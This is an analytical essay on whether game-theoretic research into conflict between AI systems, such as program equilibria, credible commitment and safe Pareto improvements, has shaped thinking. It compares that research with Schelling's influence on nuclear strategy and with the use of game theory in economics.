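# Concepts or Theorems: What Game Theory of AI Conflict Has Contributed

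## The claim and the background it needs

AI conflict theory uses game theory and decision theory to study why advanced AI systems might end up in costly conflict and how to prevent it. Such conflicts include wars between governments that leave some decisions to AI, threats by one system against another, and disputes over resources between systems with goals of their own. A small group of researchers has worked on these questions since the late 2010s, many of them at or associated with the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a British charity that began as a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation.

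Defenders of this field mostly concede the critics' charge that its theorems have changed no deployed AI system. They see its value in four concepts: credible commitment (binding one's future conduct in a way the other side has reason to believe), the commitment race (a rush to bind oneself first), the safe Pareto improvement (a change to how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off) and the extortion baseline (the outcome used to judge whether a proposal is a threat or an offer). They say these concepts changed how researchers and policymakers, including people who never read a proof, describe the risks from many interacting AI systems.

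The charge and the defence could both be true. The two sides disagree about whether the change in description happened, whether this literature caused it, and whether the change is worth much if it never leads to a decision.

### The Center on Long-Term Risk and cooperative AI

The Center on Long-Term Risk started as a student group in Switzerland and coined the term "risks of astronomical suffering", or s-risks, in 2016, according to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022*. It made conflict its main subject because its staff came to believe that strategic threats by powerful AI agents, or by humans with AI assistance, may be among the largest sources of future suffering.

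Jesse Clifton organised the work in a research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, which the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) published in January 2020. "Transformative" here means AI that brings a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The agenda covers the credibility of commitments, peaceful ways of bargaining, machine-learning systems of the time, humans who work alongside AI, and the foundations of rational choice. Clifton also anticipated the present dispute. Because much of the agenda was theoretical, he considered it important to ask whether and how such research translates into governance, and he proposed case studies of formal research that had influenced real decisions or had failed to. CLR still describes the agenda as influential on its priorities, above all its work on safe Pareto improvements.

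Academic cooperative AI is a related field with a broader scope and a less gloomy outlook. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) proposed a field devoted to problems in which agents look for ways to improve their joint welfare, from driving on a highway to keeping the peace. The proposed field was meant to do more than group existing work in game theory, multi-agent systems and human-machine interaction under one name. Caspar Oesterheld, who has published in both fields, told Filan (2023), the host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that he takes the central case to be one in which two companies or governments each build an AI system and the two systems meet in a situation with room for both cooperation and conflict.

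The two fields share people and, to some extent, money. In its *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*, CLR lists as one of its achievements that it helped scale up cooperative AI by advising the Center for Emerging Risk Research. This overlap makes credit hard to assign, because a policymaker who talks about commitment problems between AI systems may have got the idea from CLR, the academic field, or an ordinary course in international relations.

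### One game and the terms it needs

In game theory, a *game* describes who decides, what each player can do, and what each player gets for every combination of choices. The numbers for what players get are called *payoffs*. In the game of *Chicken*, two drivers, Row and Column, head straight for each other, and each can swerve or drive on. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff, and the second is Column's.

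| | Column swerves | Column drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Row drives on** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others. Chicken has two equilibria without randomness, in which one driver drives on and the other swerves. In a third, each driver drives on with probability 1/10. Against such an opponent, swerving yields −0.1 on average (a one-in-ten chance of losing 1), and so does driving on (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10), so neither driver can gain by changing strategy. They crash one time in a hundred.

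A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off. Any move from the crash to another outcome is a Pareto improvement, but a move from "Row drives on, Column swerves" to "both swerve" is not, because it makes Row worse off.

Chicken is also the smallest example of a *bargaining problem*, where all parties prefer some agreement to conflict but disagree about which agreement. Both drivers prefer every other outcome to the crash, and each most prefers the one where the other gives way. The structure is the same when two parties want the same territory, or two AI systems want the same computing power. The crash happens when each driver plays his part of the equilibrium that suits him, and the resulting pair of actions is not an equilibrium. An agent can respond perfectly to its surroundings and still end up with a bad outcome, which is why Oesterheld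 does not expect capability alone to solve the problem.

Filan raised the familiar complaint that a theory which permits several equilibria predicts little. Oesterheld replied that a theorist describing human beings can leave open which equilibrium they reach, but someone building an AI system has to pick a learning scheme, and so has to take some position on which equilibrium to aim for.

AI also makes possible a kind of game that humans can hardly play. In a *program game*, each player submits a program that can read the other's program before acting, and an equilibrium of that game is a *program equilibrium*. Oesterheld explained the standard example to Filan (2026), in episode *49* of the podcast. It uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players can either raise his own payoff by 1 or raise the other's by 3. In the ordinary game, both take the 1, although both would prefer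 to get 3. Now suppose that each player submits a program, and that one player's program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. The other player gets 3 by submitting the same text and at most 1 by submitting anything else. If both submit this program, both cooperate and neither has a reason to deviate. Oesterheld dates the idea to about 1984 and thinks that later authors reinvented it roughly three times.

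### A concept, a model, a theorem and an agenda

The same method works for the two drivers. Suppose each car runs a program that swerves if the other car's program is identical and drives on otherwise. If both drivers submit this program, both cars swerve and each driver gets 0. If one driver submits a different program, the other car drives on, and the driver who switched gets at most −1. The pair of programs is therefore an equilibrium in which nobody crashes.

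That short argument is a very small *theorem*, a conclusion that follows from stated assumptions. This one requires that each program is fully readable and runs as written, that the players submit at the same time, and that the payoffs are those in the table. Together, these assumptions make up a *model*, a simplified description of a situation, which can be more or less like the real thing. The *concept* is conditional commitment, which means binding oneself to a course that depends on what the other side has bound itself to. A diplomat could use it in drafting a treaty without having heard of program games. A *research agenda* is a list of questions that someone thinks are worth answering next, and the obvious one here is how to keep the cooperation when the two programs are not letter-for-letter the same.

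Theorems, models, concepts and agendas also fail in different ways. A valid theorem stays true whatever happens in the world, but it doesn't apply where its assumptions don't hold. For example, Oesterheld pointed out to Filan that cooperation between identical-text programs breaks down if one of them has an extra space or puts the clauses of the same rule in a different order. A model can mislead, a concept can be vague or just rename an old idea, and an agenda can go unread. "The theory went unused" is therefore at least four separate complaints, and critics make only the one about theorems.

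Some concepts depend on the formal work more than others. Program equilibrium cannot be understood without its model, since the term means a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players submit programs. Robustness is nearly the opposite. Much of the later research on program games looks for programs that keep cooperating when the other side's code differs in harmless ways. This idea has guided years of technical work, but Oesterheld concedes that the papers, including his own *Robust Program Equilibrium*, usually leave it informal. A game theorist who came to his conference poster found that strange.

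A model can also do without theorems. One example is *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), by Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at CLR. In it, two AI agents can first bind themselves to constraints on how they will bargain, open or close channels for learning about each other's commitments, or simply prepare. Once each knows which program the other has settled on, they announce their demands and what they will do if talks fail. If one wants 50 per cent of the resource and the other has committed to demanding 70, each carries out its fallback, which may be to walk away or to fight. DiGiovanni started from the program game and relaxed its assumptions, including that the players commit simultaneously and reach an equilibrium. He proves nothing about the resulting model. It is meant to give researchers a common picture for thinking about interventions, which is the kind of contribution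 the defence refers to.

### Three ways to use research

Scholars of public policy have long asked whether a common picture counts as a use of research. Social scientists in the 1970s noticed that governments paid for a great deal of research and seldom seemed to act on it. Carol Weiss argued that they were disappointed partly because they were looking for the wrong kind of use. She wrote in a 1977 article that officials "use research less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems" (quoted in Conaway, *Carrie Conaway recommends Research for policy's sake*). In *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, Weiss (1979) distinguished seven things people mean by using research.

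Her successors mostly work with a shorter list. *Instrumental use* means applying a specific research result to a specific decision or design. *Conceptual use* means using research to change how a problem is described or which options are considered. *Symbolic use* means citing research to justify a position held for other reasons, or pointing to research in progress as a reason to do nothing yet. Davies and Nutley (2015), in *Guidance in the Development of New Empirical Research*, criticise the habit of treating instrumental use as normal and picturing a decision-maker who starts from a question, searches for studies, weighs them and applies the answer.

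The definitions also set a standard of proof. Landry, who studied how to measure the use of research, defines instrumental use as a study leading people to decisions they would not have made otherwise. In AI, the evidence would be a training procedure, code or a regulation that depends on a particular result, plus some reason to believe that its makers would have chosen differently without that result. A general remark in a design document that commitments matter would not be enough.

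Conceptual use has to meet a similar test, though its advocates tend to forget this. Landry describes it as a study supplying new ideas and hypotheses that lead to new interpretations, so there must be a change from an earlier interpretation. Good evidence would be a research group or government office that used to ask only whether each AI system was safe by itself but, after contact with this literature, began to ask what two safe systems might do to each other. The options it considers should also have changed. Finding a term in a report is much weaker evidence, particularly for a term such as "credible commitment", which economists and strategists used long before anyone applied it to AI.

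Symbolic use looks much like conceptual use, and counting mentions cannot separate them. One sign of symbolic use is that the citation was added after the decision was made. Another is that the borrowed term could be removed without weakening the argument. The defence needs to distinguish the two because a field can always claim conceptual influence when nobody has acted on its results.

### Where the defence comes from

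This report reconstructs the full defence. An account of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), CLR's reviews of its own work and Oesterheld's interviews each contain only part of it.

MIRI, a nonprofit that for years worked on the mathematical foundations of AI alignment, came closest. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares (2018) described the purpose of its research as "deconfusion", which meant becoming able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. His example was infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 but need not confuse an ordinary student today, because later mathematicians worked out coherent concepts and passed them on. He readily acknowledged that machine-learning researchers were not using MIRI's theories, but they were not meant to. One of those theories was logical induction, a method for assigning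 probabilities to mathematical statements. It excited him because nobody could have written down any theory of the subject a few years earlier, not because of any particular theorem or algorithm in the paper.

This is the same argument as the defence, applied to a different subject. Soares was writing about MIRI's research, not about bargaining and threats, though he lists a result on cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma among its achievements. He also gives formal work a larger role than the defence does. He says that Michael Faraday had sound intuitions about electromagnetism, recorded in hundreds of pages of notes, but that other people could build on them properly only after James Clerk Maxwell had put them into equations. If the comparison is right, a defender who gives up the theorems may also be giving up what allowed others to build on the concepts. Soares's evidence for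 influence is also thin. He observes that concern about AI risk spread among machine-learning scientists only after its advocates had clarified their own thinking, but this doesn't show that the clearer thinking caused the spread. He also acknowledged that the case for deconfusion rested mostly on abstract arguments. MIRI has since turned towards policy and outreach, as it explained in its 2024 strategy update.

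CLR makes more modest claims. In its review of 2021 it reports better and more explicit models of future conflicts, and in its review of 2022, greater expertise in why AI systems might fight. Both claims are about what its staff understand, and in neither review does CLR assert that outsiders now think differently. According to the 2022 review, a series of posts on when technical work can reduce AI conflict "didn't get much engagement", and CLR had not shared most of that year's conflict research with the people it was for. This was partly deliberate, because CLR thinks drawing attention to s-risks could be harmful. The concepts that stayed in its internal documents cannot have changed many minds outside the organisation.

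The same review does support one piece of the defence, that in this case the concept came before the theorems. It records that Tobias Baumann published on surrogate goals (goals an agent adopts so that threats target them instead of what it originally cares about) in 2018, and that much of the conceptual work behind the 2021 paper on safe Pareto improvements was complete before 2019. CLR's reports do not contradict the critics on deployed systems. At the end of 2025, Cook (2025) wrote in *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* that the organisation had started drafting policies on safe Pareto improvements to propose to AI companies, and hoped to turn them into concrete requests during 2026.

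Oesterheld gave a different argument when Filan asked him why we shouldn't leave all these problems to a future AI that does what people want. He thought that was a fair plan for some of them, since an AI with good general technical skills will probably be at least as good as humans at tasks like designing algorithms that find good equilibria in three-player games. But the problems he usually works on are "much more conceptual", and he doubted that anyone could just specify them to a machine and get the correct answer back. That is a reason to work on concepts now and leave some of the theorems for later. It does not show that anybody has adopted the concepts, and Oesterheld agreed with Filan that people could have had some of these thoughts earlier, without AI to prompt them.

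Filan had his own reasons for doubt, which predated the field. The first was a report from Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American nuclear war plans, that the United States had apparently made little use of game theory in working out how to fight a nuclear war. As Filan understood it, game theory had been invented for that purpose.

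## What earlier game theory left to economics and nuclear strategy

*Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson 2009) traces modern game theory to definitions that John von Neumann published in 1928, before nuclear weapons existed, so Filan was not quite right about the origin. Strategists took up the theory in the 1950s and most economists a generation later, and people in both professions still disagree about what they got from it. The defence of AI conflict theory relies on this history because it seems to contain a precedent for people absorbing a theory's concepts while ignoring its theorems.

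### Rubinstein's case for concepts

In *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory* (1991), Ariel Rubinstein defended game theory as an abstract inquiry into the concepts people use when they reason about conflict, not an attempt to predict what they will do. He made this general defence long before anyone applied it to AI.

Rubinstein's main example is the word "strategy", which theorists usually take to mean a plan of action. He argued that they do not use it that way, and one of the contexts he discussed is randomised play. In the randomised equilibrium of Chicken, a driver would do exactly as well by swerving for certain, so he has no reason to randomise. The one-in-ten chance that he drives on makes more sense as the other driver's belief about him. Rubinstein concluded that an equilibrium strategy includes both a plan and the considerations that make it the best one. This clarifies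 what "strategy" means but does not predict anything about an actual driver.

He is just as firm that the theory is not a source of advice. In *The best books on Game Theory*, an interview with Roell, he said he had never seen a game theorist give advice, based on the theory, that was more useful than a layman's. He compared the subject to logic, which a good judge doesn't need to know, though it turned out to matter for computer science. He also credits part of the success of Israel's technology industry to the abstract way universities there taught computing in the 1970s and 1980s. That may be right, but he offers no evidence, and claims of indirect usefulness are often hard to support.

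Rubinstein later gave up part of this position. In *A ninny, an idiot and an economic theorist* (2026), he recalls that for years he justified economic theory as the explication of concepts. He still thinks this was probably true of the classical work on rationality, social choice, common knowledge and repeated interaction, but he sees little such explication in current theory. He now prefers to call a model a story, and illustrates this with a Chekhov story in which an employer docks his governess's wages for one invented reason after another and she thanks him for what is left.

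Rubinstein turns the story into a game. The employer has 17 pretexts for taking one rouble each. After each demand, the governess can accept it or leave with her remaining wage. Leaving costs her the equivalent of 8.5 roubles and costs the employer 100. The solution works backwards from the end. With eight or fewer pretexts left, she would lose at most 8 roubles by giving in to all of them, so she gives in. With nine left, she would lose 9, so she would rather leave, and the employer, knowing this, stops asking. With all 17 left, she expects the demands to stop after eight, so she accepts them. If the employer had 18 pretexts, the demands would stop only after nine, which would cost her more than leaving. She would refuse the first demand, so he would never make it.

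Her wage therefore rises and falls in a cycle as the number of pretexts grows. Rubinstein mockingly presents this as the only insight in the formal analysis. In his new ending, the governess refuses the first demand and walks out with a suitcase she has already packed. The parody can't prove much, since he picked a theorem that nobody wants. His change of mind matters more, because he once defended game theory for its concepts and now thinks that defence fits only certain classical works. To use the same defence, AI conflict theory would have to show that its own concepts are as good as the concept of common knowledge.

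### Insight or window-dressing

Economists who credit game theory with improving their understanding of economics also face an identification problem, because they might have done essentially the same analyses without its language. In that case, game theory contributed only terminology.

Game theory's popularity does not show what it contributed, because people adopt a theory for many reasons. Kreps, in *Game Theory and Economic Modelling*, described a mild revolution in which noncooperative game theory became central to economics. In noncooperative game theory, players choose separately, and agreements bind them only if the game provides a way to make them binding. The committee for the 2005 Nobel Prize in economics, awarded to Thomas Schelling and Robert Aumann, called game theory a universally accepted tool and language. But Field (2014), in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that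 Didn't Occur*, argues that academics and policy advisers got better careers and more honours if they could claim to apply game theory to real problems.

Better evidence would be something that people miss when they reason in words but see once they write down the game, and Myerson has an example. Two people stand near an asset worth V, and each decides whether to claim it. A sole claimant gets V, someone who defers gets nothing, and if both claim, they fight and each loses c. If everyone expects the first person to claim and the second to defer, neither gains by doing anything else, and Myerson takes this shared expectation as a model of ownership. Without such an expectation, there is another equilibrium, in which each claims with probability V/(V + c). If V is 99 and c is 1, each claims 99 per cent of the time. Each person's expected payoff is exactly 0, whatever the values of V and c.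 Unclear ownership therefore wastes the asset's entire value in this equilibrium, however small c is, whereas most people would guess that it wastes only some.

The result depends on the model, and real claimants may not behave this way. Myerson's (1992) reply to this kind of objection was to recommend a series of simple models, each showing what one or two factors might do. He thought that game theory improves our understanding of a situation only after we have worked through such a dialogue. On this view, a concept learned without the models is worth less than the defence assumes. Economists also disagree about the value of models that only relate concepts to one another. *Good and bad justifications of analytical modelling* (Sugden 2023) examines the claims economists make for such models and, as its title implies, does not accept all of them.

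### Auctions and matching

Markets that economists have designed are the best evidence that formal results can also be directly useful. One example is the placement of new doctors in hospitals. A matching is *stable* if no doctor and hospital would both prefer each other to what they got. David Gale and Lloyd Shapley proved in 1962 that a stable matching always exists when doctors apply singly, and their proof gives a procedure for finding one. Every doctor applies to her first choice. Each hospital provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choices, until no rejected doctor has anywhere left to apply. A computer can run this procedure unchanged, and the programme that places new doctors in American hospitals uses a version of it.

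The identification problem applies even here, because the American programme had reached an equivalent procedure by trial and error about ten years before the proof. The theorem added an explanation of why the procedure worked, which helped economists redesign it in the 1990s.

The other famous case is the United States government's sale of radio spectrum, which began in 1994 under auction rules that game theorists had helped to write. In an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2000), the economist John McMillan calls the auctions a rare example of public policy flowing directly from academic research, and says they raised more than $20 billion. We cannot tell from the sum how much of the revenue was due to the theory, since the licences were valuable and would have sold for a lot under many sets of rules.

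Rubinstein told Roell that the press and some game theorists were wrong to present the auctions as a triumph for the field. He thinks the public mistakes the talent of certain theorists, who would have had good ideas anyway, for the power of the theory. In support, he has since quoted two leading market designers, Alvin Roth and Robert Wilson, as saying that mathematical models play "a less heroic, stand-alone role" in practical design than in the theoretical literature. Much of practical design consists of investigation, communication and persuasion. Some of the doctors, for example, apply as couples who want jobs in the same city. Once couples take part, a stable matching may not exist, so the designers had to test on real data whether their procedure would usually find one.

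Given Rubinstein's doubts, the theorem deserves less credit, but it still deserves some. Matching comes close to Landry's standard for instrumental use, because the designers relied on a specific result about stability when they chose their procedure. Nobody has yet described a comparable case in nuclear strategy.

### What Schelling changed

Schelling, an economist at Harvard, is the best precedent for the defence. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) complained that people who made deterrence policy had received little or no help from existing theory and had to invent their own as they went along. He wrote that the scientific literature on deterrence did not begin to compare with the literature on inflation or smog. Yet he could list many things these policymakers had already worked out, for instance that a threat of massive destruction deters an enemy only if it carries an implied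 promise not to destroy him when he complies. Some of the concepts that readers now associate with Schelling therefore came from practice.

Twenty years later, Schelling wrote a new preface with a story about John Strachey, a prominent Marxist economist of the 1930s who had served in Britain's postwar Labour government. Strachey was writing a book on disarmament, and when he visited Harvard he exclaimed how much Schelling's book had done for his thinking. Schelling tried to guess which of his sophisticated ideas had made the difference, but it was a much simpler one. Strachey had known that enemies could have common interests, but he had assumed that these were separable from the conflict. He learned from the book that the two could be parts of one structure, an idea so elementary that Schelling "hadn't even known it wasn't obvious".

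This is a very good example of conceptual use, because the account includes Strachey's interpretations before and after he read the book, and his own statement that the book caused the change. But it is only one example, and it comes from Schelling, whom it flatters. Schelling also does not report that Strachey went on to recommend anything different.

The same preface contains evidence against the defence. Schelling had hoped that game theorists would turn to applications, but by 1980 he thought he had been mistaken, since with a few exceptions they had stayed at the mathematical frontier. Game theory's terms had spread more easily than the two-by-two tables that gave them an exact meaning. In journals for policymakers he found hardly any explicit use of even the most elementary theory, apart from "bits of jargon" such as "payoffs". When he put a few tables into an article on arms control,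 the editor made him remove them for fear of intimidating readers, though Schelling thought the verbal version left readers less sure of his meaning.

Robert Jervis, a political scientist whose career Schelling helped to start, read the book as an undergraduate. Jervis (2016), in *Thomas C. Schelling*, recalls that readers did not need formal game theory to grasp the book's central point, that each side tries to anticipate the other while knowing that the other is doing the same. Earlier writers had noticed that negotiators sometimes make it hard for themselves to retreat, but they attributed this to error or emotion until Schelling's work led people to see it as a tactic.

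The scholar Hedley Bull claimed that Schelling himself had not needed game theory. Schelling, who had eagerly read the standard textbook of the 1950s, complained to Jervis, "How could Hedley know how I arrived at my ideas?" Yet he also once complimented Jervis on leaving game theory out of a study of nuclear strategy. The two remarks are compatible if formal work helps people find concepts that others can then use without it. In that case, anyone making this defence can't treat the formal work as a dispensable by-product.

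Myerson makes a stronger claim for the connection, but he argues that Schelling influenced game theory. Game theorists in the 1950s mostly studied coalitions, using models that include only what each group of players can guarantee itself and leave out timing, information and commitment. Schelling's examples depended on all three. In a 1961 footnote, John Harsanyi responded to Schelling's criticism by promising to extend his theory of bargaining to noncooperative games. Three years later, Reinhard Selten ended a paper by remarking that Schelling had raised questions about commitment that the usual approach assumed away. Over the next two decades, Harsanyi, Selten and others developed ways to analyse games in which players lack information about one another or move in sequence. Myerson thinks these advances came only after Schelling had shown what a theory of conflict needed.

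Footnotes and acknowledgements from the people concerned are good evidence of influence, better than most of the evidence of influence on policy. They also fit Zeckhauser's judgement that Schelling showed economists the importance of clear concepts of threats, promises and commitments long before refined notions of equilibrium became part of their tool kit. But the concept Myerson admires led to theorems. A defender of AI conflict theory who cites Schelling to show that the theorems don't matter ignores half of what he achieved among theorists.

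### The effect on nuclear policy

Field doubts that formal theory helped with deterrence and calls it "barren" for that purpose. His main example is von Neumann, who thought that the United States and the Soviet Union were in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Von Neumann believed that if a surprise attack might destroy the enemy's weapons or will to retaliate, attacking is better whether or not the enemy attacks too, and that the only defensible policy was to attack at once. Neither side did so in four decades of the Cold War. Field concludes that a theory of rational players who care only about themselves could justify a first strike and explain a nuclear war, neither of which happened, but offered little help to anyone who wanted to keep the peace.

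The conclusion is broader than the example supports, because the advice depends on the choice of game. Here are the payoffs from another game Myerson uses, with his "friendly" and "aggressive" renamed "hold back" and "strike".

| | Other side holds back | Other side strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 50, 50 | 0, 40 |
| **Strike** | 40, 0 | 20, 20 |

A player who expects restraint does better to hold back (50 against 40), and one who expects an attack does better to strike (20 against 0). Mutual restraint and war are therefore both equilibria. If a successful surprise attack is worth 60 instead of 40, striking is better in both cases and the game becomes von Neumann's. Schelling's "reciprocal fear of surprise attack" fits the first version, in which neither side wants a war but each may start one because it thinks the other is about to.

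So attacking is not always in a player's rational self-interest. Field's wider complaint still holds, because no theorem can be used to find the number on which the result depends, or to establish which equilibrium a player should expect in the table as printed. Schelling acknowledged this in 1960, when he wrote that some essential part of the study of such games has to be empirical. The useful question to take from the table is whether an attack would be worthwhile even against an enemy who was going to hold back, and an official can ask that without drawing the table.

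Jervis believes that officials did learn to think this way. In his account, Schelling argued that the United States should aim for safety and stability rather than fewer weapons as such. Vulnerable Soviet forces, for example, endangered Americans, because a Soviet government afraid of losing its weapons might rush to use them. According to Jervis, American policy moved from disarmament to arms control in response to Schelling and his colleagues, who had close contacts with policymakers as well as readers. If Jervis is right, they changed the options a government considered, and this is the most important case of conceptual use in this history. But he was Schelling's friend and admirer, and he asserts this influence without documenting it.

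Jervis is more careful about Schelling's influence on Berlin policy. In 1961, as Soviet pressure on the city grew, the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy put a paper by Schelling into President Kennedy's weekend reading. It dealt with ways to raise the risk of war gradually instead of choosing between surrender and annihilation. American policy soon changed, but Jervis thinks it impossible to know whether the paper was the reason. Schelling also often gets credit for the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. Jervis doesn't mention it, and the idea that enemies should be able to talk during a crisis owes little to game theory.

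Field finds few traces of Schelling in the policy of the 1950s, and the dates support him. President Eisenhower approved a paper rejecting preventive war in the autumn of 1954. Schelling's first essays on bargaining came out in 1956 and 1957, so they played no part in that decision, the most important one made against von Neumann's advice.

Field also gives an example of how easily one can mistake why an institution adopts an idea. Analysts at RAND, a research institute close to the Air Force, had argued for "counterforce", which meant aiming at military targets and sparing cities. The Air Force's chief, Thomas White, scorned such restraint in June 1958 but supported counterforce two years later. Field attributes the change to the Navy's new submarine missiles, which threatened the Air Force's budget but were accurate enough only to hit cities, so the Navy could not perform a counterforce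 mission. On this account, the Air Force's use of RAND's idea was symbolic, and a historian who counted mentions of the idea would wrongly credit RAND with the change.

An article in Military Strategy Magazine reports that Schelling advised John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defence, on the direction of the Vietnam War, including Rolling Thunder, the bombing of North Vietnam that began in 1965. The bombing was supposed to make Hanoi negotiate by hurting it and threatening worse, and it failed. The plan resembles Schelling's theory of coercion, in which the harm still to come gives more leverage than the harm already done. The article presumes that his ideas helped shape what McNaughton expected from the campaign, but it calls the extent of Schelling's involvement unclear. It cites the journalist Fred Kaplan, among others, for the link, and notes that Schelling's biographer, Robert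 Dodge, vigorously disputes Kaplan's account.

Jervis rejects most of the charge. He agrees that McNaughton was Schelling's protégé, but says that the administration limited the bombing mainly because it feared Chinese intervention and the reaction abroad. He adds that declassified records show President Johnson lacked confidence and thought more crudely than the theory would suggest. This defence is plausible, but it would work equally well against the claim that Schelling influenced arms control. In both cases he had personal access to officials, the policy resembled his ideas, and other motives could explain it. If that pattern proves he influenced arms control, it also makes him partly responsible for Rolling Thunder.

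Schelling later said that his theories had never directly influenced American policy in the Cold War. He had an obvious motive for saying so, since critics blamed him for the bombing, but his denial still counts against any claim of instrumental use. The denial covers only direct influence, so he may still have changed how officials saw their choices. Jervis even wonders whether commitments became common after 1960 because Schelling had persuaded decision-makers to make them.

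### How far the precedent reaches

Strachey's case shows that concepts can be useful without theorems. But some of Schelling's concepts came from the experience of officials, and much of the relevant mathematics came later, so his concepts were not what remained of theorems that people had forgotten. The precedent is therefore a much stronger reason to support people who think as Schelling did than to prove theorems in the hope of finding a useful concept.

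He is also a hand-picked example. People remember Schelling because his ideas lasted, and nobody keeps a list of the strategic concepts of the 1950s that had no lasting influence. Even his success was slow. The Nobel Prize committee noted that his vision and Aumann's took a long time to be fully realised, and dated the general acceptance of game theory mainly to the 25 years before 2005. AI conflict theory is less than ten years old. Its defenders can fairly say that it is too early to call the work a failure, but they can't cite Schelling's success as if their field had already matched it.

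Schelling had advantages that the newer field lacks. He ran war games at Camp David for senior officials in 1961 and wrote much of the first draft of a later book as a top secret government report. CLR, by contrast, has kept much of its work on conflict from outsiders, partly by choice. Schelling's account of commitment was also new to most of his readers, while the newer field starts from a familiar idea.

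The two are also meant for different users. A president can act on the idea that a frightened enemy is dangerous without defining "frightened". Someone building an AI agent to bargain needs more precise concepts, because they have to specify, or train into it, what it should treat as a threat and when it should give way. In this respect the work is closer to placing doctors in hospitals, where the theorem was useful, than to advising Kennedy. But rival AI developers have no equivalent of the organiser whose rules the doctors and hospitals all follow.

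## Credible commitment and commitment races

Even without an organiser, each AI developer can make rules for itself. Such a rule is a *credible commitment* only if it binds the developer and the other party has reason to believe that it does. In a game of Chicken, a driver who secretly throws away his steering wheel can no longer swerve, but the other driver doesn't know this and has no new reason to give way. If he keeps the wheel and merely swears that he will never swerve, the other driver has no reason to believe him.

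### Winning by giving up options

Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the owner would sell it for as little as $15,000. Both prefer any price in between to no sale, and each knows the other would rather concede than lose the deal, so the price is not determined. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes how the buyer can secure a low price. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he would walk away. Once the owner sees the bet, she can take $16,000 or keep the house. The buyer gains by making any price above $16,000 worse for himself than no sale. As Schelling put it, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

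Schelling also pointed out that the owner can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. The third party will probably accept, because he gets nothing if the house sells for $16,000. The haggling then just moves to the third party, so the bet binds the buyer only if that person is hard to reach or has his own reasons never to renegotiate. Other commitments are imperfect in similar ways. Union leaders stir up their members until the leaders could not accept a lower wage even if they wanted to. Diplomats negotiate under a law that their legislature won't meet in time to change. Neither side can tell exactly how strong such a commitment is, and Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to make one. He wrote that in most of the world, who can commit, how, and whether the other side will notice are empirical questions.

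A *threat*, in Schelling's sense, is a commitment to do something one would rather not do if the other party refuses to comply. A country that says it will start a nuclear war over a small encroachment is making a threat, and has to find a way to bind itself to an act that would by then be pointless. If it says it will fight when invaded, it may only be reporting what it would do anyway. A *promise* is a commitment to the other party, and people need one whenever an agreement leaves somebody with a reason to cheat. A kidnapper may want to release his prisoner, and the prisoner would gladly swear never to identify him, but neither can find a way to make the oath binding. Companies can make binding promises because they have what lawyers call the right to be sued, without which nobody would lend to them.

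Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of university lecture notes, points out that threats and promises also differ in when they burden their maker: a threat does so if it fails, a promise if it succeeds. A threat that works is never carried out, so its maker is tempted to threaten something enormous. The only limit Schelling saw is that the other side may find such a threat too awful to believe.

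### Deals that nobody can bind themselves to keep

Schelling mostly asked how a commitment wins a bargain. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked what happens when nobody can make one. Because war is costly for both sides, there is nearly always a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon found two main reasons why rational governments might still fail to reach it. They have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. Or they can both see a good settlement, but at least one of them cannot bind itself to honour it, which is known as the *commitment problem*.

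His most important case is a state whose rival is growing stronger. In a simplified version of his model, two states divide 10 units this year and another 10 next year. A war costs each of them 2, and the winner takes everything from then on. The declining state would win a war with probability 0.7 this year but only 0.1 next year. If it waits, fighting will be worth 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1 to it, so it would rather get nothing than fight, and its rival will offer nothing. Peace therefore gives it at most this year's 10 units. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 20 − 2 = 12, so it attacks.

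Both states would have done better with a settlement that gave the declining state 6.5 units in each year. It would have received 13 in total instead of 12, and its rival 7 instead of 0.3 × 20 − 2 = 4. The rising state would promise this today, but next year it will have no reason to keep its word, so the problem arises even though neither side has misjudged the other. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it would later have to accept, not a later attack. If it could commit now to fighting next year rather than accepting nothing, it would keep its bargaining power and have no need to attack. The rising state could also prevent war by giving away some of its new strength.

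Powell (2006) argued that disputes over things that cannot be divided, which Fearon's readers had often treated as a separate cause of war, are really commitment problems. The parties could draw lots for a holy city if they could trust the loser to accept the result. Powell also noted that how much the concept explains depends on how the inability to commit leads to fighting. Saying that a war broke out because nobody could commit is only part of an explanation. In the two-year example, the explanation also needs the fall from 0.7 to 0.1.

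### What AI might add

*Conditional Recall* (2025) lists the usual faults of human commitment devices: contracts leave cases out and are costly to enforce, while reputation requires accurate monitoring and patient players. An AI system might commit more credibly because, unlike a person, it can be open to inspection. The rising state could delegate next year's division to a program that offers 6.5 units and let its rival read the code.

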